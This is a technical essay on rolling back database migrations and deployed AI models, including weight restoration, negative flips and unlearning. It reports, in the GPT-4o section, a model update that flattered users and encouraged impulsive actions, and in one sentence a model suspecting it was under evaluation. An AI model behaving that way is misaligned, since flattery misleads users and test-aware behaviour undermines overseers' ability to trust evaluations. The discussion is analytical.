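AWS calls its rehearsed rollbacks upgrade-downgrade testing. Its engineers learned how to set up the test environment from two mistakes. In one case, each service had only one test server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. In the other, the team had several servers but upgraded them all at once to save time. In both cases, the software change passed its tests but caused errors in production. AWS now tests with several servers per service and the same deployment settings as in production. Each test stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once.

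DynamoDB's engineers run upgrade and downgrade tests on its components before every deployment. They then roll the software back and test whether it still works, because the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade, and ordinary testing often misses this. In production they deploy to a small set of machines first, and the system rolls back automatically if errors or delays exceed set limits. Automatic rollback would be dangerous without the earlier tests, since nobody would have checked whether the old version could still read the data.

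GitLab's testing guide describes a simpler test for individual migrations, in which the developer states what should be true of the database before and after the migration. The test runs the migration, checks the "after" statements, reverses the migration and checks the "before" statements again. In the notation used earlier, this tests whether *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for some sample data. It can catch a reverse script that omits a column, but no user saves anything between the migration and its reversal, so it can't reveal a later write that won't fit the old schema. AWS's procedure runs simulated traffic throughout, so it is the better guide to a rollback in production.

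The test still catches only the problems that its simulated traffic triggers. If no simulated customer places an order worth more than an int can hold, the test will pass. Zhang and colleagues' findings are somewhat encouraging, at least for upgrades. More than 80% of the failures they studied would have appeared in a test with two consecutive versions, and over 70% needed only workloads already in the developers' tests. The testing tool they built on this basis found 20 unknown upgrade failures in four systems.

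### The dispute over reverse scripts

Many migration tools let developers write a reverse script, or down migration, for each change. If the migration adds a column, the reverse script drops it. Engineers disagree about whether to run these scripts on live data.

Atlas argues against reverse scripts in an essay whose author had worked on projects with thousands of them but never used one on a real system. When the company interviewed software engineers from many industries, it found only one team that routinely did, and that team wasn't happy with the results. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a company with a product to sell, but its arguments are sound. Developers write a reverse script before the migration runs, on the assumption that the migration will succeed. If it was supposed to add two columns and stopped after one, the script that removes both will fail too. If the migration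 succeeded, the script deletes whatever users have since put in the new columns. The reverse script is also missing when an automated deployment system rolls back, because the system installs the earlier version's files, which were written before the script.

The half-finished migration is the easier problem to prevent. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, can run most schema migrations as a single transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. MySQL can't do this for schema changes, so a migration with several steps may stop partway. Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* distinguishes a migration that failed from one that succeeded but was a bad idea. On PostgreSQL, only the second kind needs a rollback, because a failed migration leaves nothing to clean up and the developer can correct the cause and run it again.

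OpenStack's developers were more concerned about whether data could be trusted after a downgrade. Morgan Fainberg raised this question in the mailing-list debate before the project dropped downgrades. Fainberg suspected that the project provided reverse scripts mainly because it always had, which led users to expect them to work. Taylor (2015), in *SQL Schema Downgrades and Related Issues*, agreed, predicted that the scripts would probably fail on real data, and advised operators to "fail forward or restore from backup". OpenStack's eventual proposal also cited the scripts' minimal testing and a lack of demand for supporting them.

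Taylor's two alternatives suit different situations. Restoring a backup discards everything users have saved since, so it makes sense when the team finds the fault before many users have returned, or when the data is so badly damaged that nobody can tell which records are right. Rolling forward keeps the new data, but users have to live with the fault until the fix is ready, so it suits a team that understands the fault and can release a fix quickly.

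Redgate's *How to Avoid Rollbacks in Database DevOps*, from another maker of database tools, recommends combining rolling forward with expand and contract. It argues that small, frequent releases make this practical, because a team that has changed only a few things can quickly find the one that went wrong. Redgate's *Rollback guidance* (2021) adds that if a migration drops a column from a very large table, copying the data first so that a reverse script could restore it might add hours to the deployment.

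Even so, Redgate accepts reverse scripts as "training wheels" for some organisations. A regulated company may have internal rules that require them. Some organisations lose too much money per second of downtime to wait for a new release, and others still make large changes a few times a year. Redgate suggests that they record how long they spend writing and testing the scripts and how often they use one in production, which seems a good way to decide whether the scripts are worth the effort. Redgate's migration tool, Flyway, supports reverse scripts. Its *Undo migrations* documentation advises care with destructive changes and notes that the scripts assume the whole migration succeeded.

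GitLab requires developers to make every migration reversible, because a bug or security hole might force a downgrade. But when a migration causes problems on its own live service, GitLab releases a fix instead of reversing the migration, and it tells customers who run the software themselves to restore the backup from before the upgrade. The reverse scripts are mainly for developers, who need to switch their test databases between versions. If a migration has destroyed information, the developer writes a reverse script that does nothing and adds a comment explaining why. The tool can then record the migration as reversed, so a downgrade may finish without an error even though the old data hasn't been restored.

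Atlas later partly changed its position. Its users kept asking for a way to undo migrations, and in 2024 it introduced a command that works out the reversal from the actual state of the database when the operator runs it. The command can therefore reverse a migration that stopped halfway. By default, it also checks for data before deleting anything. In one example, it confirms that a table of logs is empty before dropping it. The check prevents the reversal from deleting new data, but it can't recover what the original migration deleted. In another example, where a migration has dropped a column of account names, the command adds the column back without the names. Prisma also generates the reversal when a developer asks for it, and treats it as a new migration. It marks destructive steps, and the developer can add a step that first copies the data somewhere safe.

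Reverse scripts are reasonable where nobody needs the data they would delete, as in most developers' test databases or a live table that is still empty. They are also fine for changes that don't affect the data, such as renaming a column, as long as the old program is restored at the same time. The critics are right about scripts that would delete data customers have added to a live table.

### Keeping the old structure up to date

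There is another option for a live table, which is to keep the old version of it and continue to update it after the migration. Guevara and Noach, in *Behind the scenes*, explain how PlanetScale, a company that runs databases with Vitess, does this. Suppose an operator wants to drop the column `title` from a table of users. The software goes through these steps:

1. It creates an empty copy of the table, known as a shadow table, and drops `title` there.
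2. It copies the existing rows into the shadow table, along with any changes that users make in the meantime.
3. When the two tables match, it briefly holds back new writes and swaps them, so that the shadow table goes into service.
4. It keeps the old table, which still has the titles, and applies every new write to that one too.

If the application breaks because it needed the titles, the operator can swap the tables back. Earlier users still have their titles, and nobody loses the morning's work. The old table in effect serves as the kind of side table Auge recommends. But in Guevara and Noach's example, a user called Savannah joined between the two swaps, and she has no title after the second because there was nowhere to enter one.

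Vitess offers this reversal for 24 hours after a migration, and only for the most recent migration on each table. It records the point in the database's change log where the swap took place, so it only has to apply the changes made since then instead of copying the whole table again. The reversal fails if one of those changes doesn't fit the old table, as with the number too big for an int column.

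Companies use the same idea when they move a whole database from one product to another. After the move, software sends each new write back to the original database. *Rollback Plan*, Cockroach Labs' guide for customers moving to its database, CockroachDB, calls this failback replication. If some users are still writing to the original, the company needs replication in both directions. It could instead change its application to write to both databases, which allows the fastest return but makes the application more complicated. For a low-risk system that can tolerate losing some data, Cockroach Labs considers sorting out the differences by hand enough.

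Redgate doubts that replication can make blue-green switching work for databases in general. If a migration has moved a column to another table or rewritten its data, the software must be able to translate each later write for the old structure. The two databases may also end up with different data if a write succeeds in one and fails in the other.

Cockroach Labs and Redgate disagree less than they appear to, because Cockroach Labs is mainly concerned with moving data between products. If the tables stay much the same, nearly every write has an obvious counterpart in the old database, and failback replication should work well. Redgate is discussing migrations that change the tables themselves, and whether failback replication works for those depends on the change. After the shop has merged its name columns, a new customer might sign up as Anna Maria Lopez, and replication software couldn't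 determine how to split that name between the old columns. The shop could avoid this by continuing to ask for first and last names separately until it was sure it wouldn't go back.

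## Can a deployed AI model be switched back to its previous version?

An operator can switch a deployed model back if its weights stay fixed during use and someone has kept the previous set. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025, and it took about a day. Restoring weights involves none of the problems that make a database hard to restore. But an operator may need days or weeks to notice that a new model is worse, and prompts or products adapted to the new model may not work with the old one.

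### What the switch needs

Blue-green deployment suits a model whose weights can't be altered by use. In effect, the weights are always in the read-only mode that Fowler suggests for a trial. After a million conversations the file is identical to the one the developer released, so there are no missed transactions to copy across and no new records to convert. To roll back, the operator loads the old weights on a second set of machines, tests them, and routes requests there.

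Keeping the old weights is cheap. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes,

which fits on a memory stick. Large commercial models need far more space, but storage still costs little compared with the machines that run them.

People who use a model over the internet usually have no copy of its weights, so they can return to an old version only while the provider still offers it. In November 2026 OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, while some users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. According to the news site Techyes, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT,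 Nick Turley, called the removal "a miss", and the company promised to give notice in future. Retiring a model resembles the contract stage of a database migration because the provider no longer has to maintain two versions but can no longer switch back quickly.

The software that runs the model must also match the weights. A program called a tokenizer turns text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the weights work only with the numbering used in training. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares several pairs of successive models. Version 0.3 of one model, Mistral, kept the 32,000 tokens of version 0.2 and added 768. If a service saved conversations as token numbers under version 0.3 and then switched back, version 0.2 would have no entry for the added tokens, much as an int column can't store three billion. Meta's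 Llama 2 and Llama 3 use unrelated tokenizers, so almost every saved number would mean something else. A service that saves conversations as plain text avoids this problem.

Keeping spare hardware for the previous version is expensive, and a company that serves hundreds of millions of people is unlikely to have a second set of AI chips idle. It can instead reload its machines in groups, running both versions until the switch is complete, but this takes longer than changing a router's setting to redirect users.

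### How OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the last row, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

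| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to the previous version |
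| Tuesday 29 April | Finished with free users overnight and planned to finish with paying users later that day |

The full rollback took around 24 hours, which is slow compared with switching off a feature flag. OpenAI attributes the time to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems, and doesn't mention whether a hardware shortage contributed. Users had the faulty version for longer before OpenAI decided to revert it than during the rollback, because OpenAI spent the weekend working out whether anything was wrong.

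By changing the system prompt, OpenAI rolled forward, leaving the faulty weights in place and adding instructions to counter them. It could do this within hours because a system prompt is only text, and it reports that the change removed much of the harm. The change was less reliable at fixing the underlying behaviour. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is embedded in the weights and an operator can't simply switch it off. Parakhin was an outsider, but OpenAI evidently didn't consider the prompt sufficient either, since it began the full rollback the next day.

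Restoring the old weights removed the flattery, but it also removed the update's work on memory and fresher data. A developer can't turn off one change in a trained model, as a feature flag allows in conventional software, because training mixes the effects of all the changes in the same weights. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately but released them to users only as a single combined model.

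When the old version is known to be acceptable, it makes sense to change the prompt first and then switch models, as OpenAI did, since the new prompt limits the harm during the slower switch. The operator should then review the prompt, because an instruction written to restrain a flattering model might make the older one curt.

The rollback changed how ChatGPT answered the next question. It couldn't withdraw advice that people had already followed, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, put the number of weekly users at 500 million. Conversations from that weekend also remained. If a user continued one on Wednesday, the restored model would read the flattering replies as part of the conversation, and might carry on in the same tone. (Saved user memories can have a similar effect over a longer time.)

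### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, gave generally good results, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it.

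The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to the model before each release and judge how it feels. Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy, which wasn't on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the numbers were favourable. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, regards this as the biggest mistake, and OpenAI also calls it the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the company doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

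The A/B test had a more basic weakness. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied on the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Because the company had trained the model to please users and then tested whether it pleased them, a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

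### What a canary has to measure

An A/B test is a kind of canary release. Canary releases work well for code partly because faults in code often cause requests to fail, but a sycophantic model still returns its answers on time and in the right format, and users may rate them more highly than before. If, for example, 80% of ratings are positive in the control group and 83% in the canary group, an automatic system that monitors errors, delays and ratings will pass the new version. A rollback that depends on errors exceeding a limit won't be triggered either.

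Some faults in behaviour also take time to appear. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A two-day trial, however many users it includes, can't measure the regret of someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant but may lose money on it months later.

A longer trial is more practical for models than for most software, because developers release models less often. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so waiting two more weeks would have delayed each one only slightly. The people in the trial would bear the risk for those two extra weeks, though, so a longer trial should include fewer people.

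A team should also measure the suspected fault directly. To detect sycophancy, for instance, it can ask the model the same question twice, with the user appearing to favour opposite answers, then count how often the model agrees both times and compare the result with the old version's. The measure is useful only as long as nobody trains the model to score well on it. This approach works only for faults that someone has thought of, so the vague impressions of experienced testers are still valuable.

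OpenAI's remedies cover some of this. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give testers' impressions more weight even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers may notice strange behaviour quickly, but they are probably keener on AI than the average user, so their approval is weak evidence that other users would approve.

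Evidence from before a release is even weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that this suspicion had influenced a choice the model made.

### When the weights are not at fault

Users can receive worse answers although nobody has touched the weights. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how this happened to its Claude models in August and early September 2025. The causes all lay in the software and settings used to run them:

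- From 5 August, the router sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.
- On 25 August, a faulty setting began to put stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones, into some English answers.
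- At about the same time, a change in how the software chose each token exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip.

Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September. It reversed the change in token selection for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, on 4 September. It did the same for the older Opus 3 on 12 September, when *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, recorded that the fault affected that model too. Anthropic handled the router by rolling forward, and began to install a correction on 4 September.

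Anthropic was slow to detect the faults, even though they were ordinary software bugs. Claude runs on three kinds of hardware, and users on each saw different symptoms at different rates. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A language model can often finish a plausible answer after producing one wrong word, whereas a conventional program may crash if it mishandles one value.

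Restoring July's weights would not have fixed the problem here, because they were the same as August's. An operator therefore needs to save the weights together with the serving software, its settings and the system prompt. Otherwise, a team that returns to the previous version may restore only the weights and leave the fault in place.

In spring 2026, Anthropic again had to sort out a mixture of changes after users complained about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Fortune (2026) described a backlash that began before the company confirmed the faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the faults to changes in the product around the model, while the same models worked normally for customers who used them directly through its API.

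| Change | Released | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks before it answers | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes an idle session; a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt limits on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

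Reverting each change was easy once Anthropic had identified it, but identifying it took much longer. Because the changes affected different users on different dates, together they looked like a broad, irregular decline. Google warns of the same confusion when a team runs several canaries at once. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

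The lower thinking default was a different kind of mistake because it worked as designed. In Anthropic's tests, it had made answers slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. The company judged that a good trade, but users disagreed. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, so restoring the old value for everyone did more than offering a choice.

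### Better on average, worse on some questions

Even without any bug, an improved model may fail at something its predecessor could do. Researchers call this a negative flip: the old version answers a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

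negative flip rate = P(new is wrong | old is right).

The measurements cover five updates of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tests included MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: negative flip rate | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: negative flip rate |
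|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

The move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 shows how a small gain can hide many changes. Out of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the old model answered 1,245 correctly, and the new one got 365 of those wrong. Its overall accuracy nevertheless rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions, so it must have gained about

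365 + 63 = 428

answers that the old model had wrong. On the question of which animal is the loudest on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

Returning to Qwen2.5 would recover the 365 correct answers that Qwen3 lost, but it would give up the 428 that Qwen3 gained, which are about a third of everything Qwen3 got right. Users who had never seen the old model would experience the rollback as an update that broke things. Developers therefore can't decide to revert based only on complaints about negative flips, because the people who benefit from the new version have had no reason to complain.

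These rates probably overstate how much ability the models lost. On MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu had the models pick an option without working through the problem, and Qwen2.5 was right only about 41% of the time. Some of its correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which the next version wouldn't reliably repeat. The much lower rate on GSM8K, where the models reasoned before answering and Qwen2.5 already did well, fits this explanation. The researchers also took only one answer per question from each model, and they cite Cacioli (2026), who argues that repeated answers give a more reliable measure. The models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, so the exact percentages may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

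The subject is older than today's chatbots. Yan and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021 for programs that recognise images, and Xie and colleagues extended it to language in the same year. As *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains, Xie's group treated an update as a problem with a constraint: make the new model as accurate as possible, provided that

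negative flip rate ≤ *c*,

where *c* is zero or some small number. This is hard to enforce directly. In practice they trained the new model on the task and, at the same time, rewarded it for giving outputs similar to the old model's, a technique known as distillation. In 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a new language model more compatible with its predecessor. Schumann and colleagues proposed mixing the two sets of weights in the same year, according to *RAGFlip* (2026). In its simplest form, such a mixture is

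*w* = (1 − *a*) × *w*_old + *a* × *w*_new,

where *a* = 0 gives the old model and *a* = 1 the new one. A value in between may keep most of the improvement with fewer negative flips.

All of these methods make it safer to update to a new model, but they do little to make it safer to switch back, because the old model still lacks whatever the new one learned. A developer also has to apply most of them while preparing the update, before anyone knows whether it will cause problems.

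An operator who keeps both versions running can instead revert individual requests by sending them to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions. For the Gemma update, on a set of programming tasks, it repaired 29.4% of the negative flips (questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong) and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. For Llama 3.1, on another programming set, it repaired 30.8% but left overall accuracy unchanged, because the old model failed on as many questions that the new one would have answered correctly. On GSM8K, with Qwen2.5 as the new version, accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

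It is hard to predict which questions are risky. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions. For programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer helped more often. No measure worked best for every update, and Sheng and Lu chose theirs after seeing the results, which an operator can't do with live traffic. Running two models permanently is also expensive for such modest gains.

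### Prompts and products tuned to the new model

Developers adapt a product to each model. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 several weeks before the model's release, because it tended to write too much. Among other changes, Anthropic added instructions to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It withdrew these limits four days later. When engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, they found that the limits had lowered performance on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

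If Anthropic had responded to the complaints by putting users back on Opus 4.6, they would still have had the harmful instructions. Two models and two prompts make four combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | The service before the update | What users get if the operator restores only the weights |
| **New model** | What users get if the operator restores only the prompt | The service after the update |

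Teams test the new model with the new prompt and have experience of the old model with the old prompt, but they may never have run the other two combinations. After a rollback, the shop's assistant could easily end up running the old model with the new prompt. Suppose the new model correctly identifies which refunds need a manager's approval from a single sentence in the prompt, so an employee deletes the page of examples that the old model needed. Even if the old weights are restored exactly, the assistant will start approving refunds that it shouldn't.

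Anthropic now has its developers restrict changes meant for one model to that model. The model's version in effect acts as a feature flag, so switching back to Opus 4.6 also switches off the instructions written for 4.7. This works for text that the provider controls. The provider can't revert the prompts that other companies have written, or their programs that read the model's answers. Even a slight change in the layout of an answer may stop such a program.

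The search index needs similar care. Many systems use a separate model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then look for documents whose embeddings are similar to that of the user's question. A different embedding model generally produces embeddings that can't be compared with the existing ones, so an upgrade means recalculating the whole index. If the operator then discards the old index, going back means recalculating it again. *RAGFlip* cites Shen and colleagues (2020), who avoided the recalculation by training new embedding models to remain comparable with the old ones. This is close to AWS's rule that the old version must be able to read what the new one writes. Even a compatible index can produce negative flips, since a search system may improve on average and still stop finding the right document for particular questions.

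### Rehearsing the return

AWS's upgrade-downgrade test would work for a model too, but the team would have to check more than whether requests succeed.

Before the upgrade, the team should record the old version's answers to a fixed set of prompts, with random sampling turned off, and the probabilities the model gave to each token. After the rollback, the restored version should closely reproduce both on every kind of hardware in use. Small numerical differences are normal, so the team has to decide in advance how much variation to accept. This check is meant to catch the sort of serving fault Anthropic had in 2025, and it would also expose a mismatched tokenizer or a forgotten setting.

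The simulated traffic should include conversations that begin with one version and continue with the other, since some users will be mid-conversation during the switch. The team should also run the old weights with everything that will remain in place after the switch: the current system prompt, tools, search index and saved notes. If a part is supposed to revert with the model, the test should confirm that it does.

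To judge the answers, the team needs test cases from its own work. It should count both the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. It should also weight each case by the harm an error would do, since the shop would accept fifty clumsier greetings to prevent one refund from going to the wrong person. Asking the models each question several times would help separate real changes from chance. The cases should also cover the old version's known weaknesses. If the new model had closed a loophole that let customers talk the assistant into giving them free goods, restoring the old model would reopen it, and by then customers may know how to use it.

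Finally, the team should time the whole exercise at realistic scale. OpenAI took about a day to switch back to a version that had served the same users the week before. To stop a harmful model within minutes, an operator would need a prompt change, a fallback to another model already in service, or a way to turn the feature off while the old weights load.

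## What can be undone once learning is written into the weights?

An operator can load a checkpoint to undo everything a model has learned since it was saved. It is much harder to remove one lesson and keep what the model learned afterwards.

Suppose the web shop starts training its assistant every night on the day's conversations. On Monday, staff working from a faulty document promise customers refunds for 60 days instead of 30, and that night the assistant learns to do the same. The shop notices on Saturday. By then four more nights of training have improved the assistant's Portuguese and taught it about a new range of coats.

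Full reversal means loading Sunday's checkpoint. This restores every weight exactly, but the model loses its Portuguese and what it learned about the coats along with the 60-day promise. Selective reversal would remove only Monday's lesson. It aims to produce the model the shop would have if it had skipped Monday's training, which is the most ambitious of the three meanings of "undo". With the right records, the shop could do this by starting from Sunday's checkpoint and repeating the training from the four later nights. That may cost too much for a large model, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

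### Why a lesson can't simply be subtracted

The obvious shortcut is to record how much each lesson changes the weights and later subtract the change. A model with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show why this fails. The weight starts at 0, and each lesson has a target value for it. The loss, which measures how wrong the model is, is ½(*w* − target)². Its slope is *w* − target, so a training step with a step size of 0.5 gives

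new *w* = *w* − 0.5 × (*w* − target),

which moves the weight halfway to the target. Lesson A has a target of 10 and lesson B a target of 4.

| Training | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 10) | 5 |
| B, after A | 5 − 0.5 × (5 − 4) | 4.5 |
| B alone | 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 4) | 2 |

The recorded change for A is +5. Subtracting it from the final weight gives

4.5 − 5 = −0.5,

but a model trained on B alone would be at 2. The edited model is even further from B's target than the untrained model was.

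The subtraction fails because B's change depended on where A had left the weight. Starting from 0, B would have raised the weight by 2. Starting from 5, B lowered it by 0.5 to correct A's overshoot. Subtracting A's change removes the overshoot but not B's correction for it.

The right amount to subtract was 2.5, because B's step halved A's contribution. Each further lesson with this step size would halve it again, so after ten lessons, counting B's, only about 0.005 of A's original 5 would remain. A developer can work that out in this toy model, but in a network with billions of weights, the effect of a later step depends on its data and on all the other weights at that moment. The optimizer's running averages make the calculation harder still, because they carry traces of one lesson into later steps.

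Subtraction works only for the most recent lesson. Subtracting B's change of −0.5 from 4.5 gives 5, the weight just before B. Vitess has a similar limit, since it can reverse only the latest migration on each table.

### The comparison with old code

Programmers often undo an old change while keeping later ones. They record their work as commits, which are sets of changes to the source code, and a tool such as Git can revert an old commit by applying the opposite change. This often works even after hundreds of later commits, because most of them changed other parts of the program. If a later commit changed the same lines, the tool normally reports a conflict and a programmer resolves it.

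Reverting code can also fail without a warning. Suppose, in a parallel to the one-weight example, that one commit adds a €5 packing fee to every order. A programmer then decides that totals are slightly too high and takes off €0.50 in a second commit, which changes a different file. Git will revert the first commit without reporting a conflict, and the shop will start giving every customer a €0.50 discount.

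Code and weights differ in degree, but the difference is large. Commits often don't affect one another, whereas a step of ordinary training usually adjusts most of a model's weights, and all the model's other abilities use those same weights. A programmer who investigates the strange discount can read the second commit and see what it was for, but nobody can read the purpose of a change to eight billion numbers, and subtracting such a change never produces a conflict message.

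### Subtracting recorded changes in practice

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) tried this subtraction in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*. Models train on data in small groups called batches. The developer records which examples were in each batch and how the batch changed the weights. To remove unwanted data later, the developer subtracts from the weights the changes made by every batch that contained it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model differs from one that never saw those batches, for the reason the one-weight example shows, but they argue that the difference is small when few batches are involved.

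Their tests on image-recognition models partly support this. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed at most 1% of the batches. It dropped quickly when they removed more, but a little further training restored it. They also tried an attack that guesses whether particular images were in the training data. It identified about 97% of the targeted images before the subtraction and none immediately afterwards.

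These tests show that the models forgot the data and still worked, but not that they matched models that had never seen it, which is the goal of a selective rollback. For example, a weight of −0.5 would pass a test for having forgotten lesson A.

*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that the method does more harm with larger batches. This makes sense, because subtracting a batch also removes what its harmless examples taught. Storage is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights, one full record of changes takes about 16 gigabytes, so 100,000 training steps would need

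100,000 × 16 gigabytes = 1.6 million gigabytes.

A developer can save space by recording only the batches that might need removing, but has to predict which ones those are.

### Training against a lesson

A developer without such records can use gradient ascent, which trains the model further to raise its loss on the unwanted data. This method needs only the final model and that data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the outcome of gradient ascent depends on the order in which the model learned its training data.

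The one-weight model has the same problem. Training on B and then A moves the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 6, whereas training on A and then B ends at 4.5. Either way, removing A should leave the weight at 2. Each step of gradient ascent on A, with the same step size as before, adds 0.5 × (*w* − 10) to the weight.

| Order of training | Before removal | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
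| A, then B | 4.5 | 1.75 | −2.375 |
| B, then A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Gap between them | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.375 |

One step is nearly right for the first model but not enough for the second. The gap between them grows by half at every step, so a procedure that ignores the order of training can't bring both models to 2. Yu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models with many weights that had learned two datasets in opposite orders. The gap between the two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of removal steps, so at most one can stay close to a model retrained without the unwanted data.

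Language models are too complicated for that proof, so the researchers tested five of them, with about 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, with the refusals coming first, second, third or last. They then removed the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants. For the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

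Training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answers, in six different orders, and then removed one wording. The other wording also became unlikely after two of the orders but survived after the remaining four, so checking only for the removed wording would have wrongly suggested that the removal had succeeded.

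In nearly every combination of model and method, the refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. This is a problem for rollback because operators often want to undo the latest update. Restoring a checkpoint, by contrast, is least disruptive when little has happened since it was saved.

The proof and experiments cover only methods that use the unwanted data alone and ignore the model's history. A method that also uses saved checkpoints or some of the data worth keeping might do better.

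### Adapters

Another approach is to keep a lesson separate from the start. A language model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. The common kind of adapter, known as low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves an original matrix *W*₀ untouched and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*₀. (The letters have nothing to do with the two lessons.) While the adapter is on, the model uses

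*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the adapter needs only

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers,

or about 0.4% as many.

The operator can switch the adapter off by leaving out *BA*, which returns the model to its original weights, *W*₀. This is the closest counterpart to a feature flag. If OpenAI had trained the memory improvements in its flattering GPT-4o update as a separate adapter, it might have been able to keep them when it withdrew the rest of the update.

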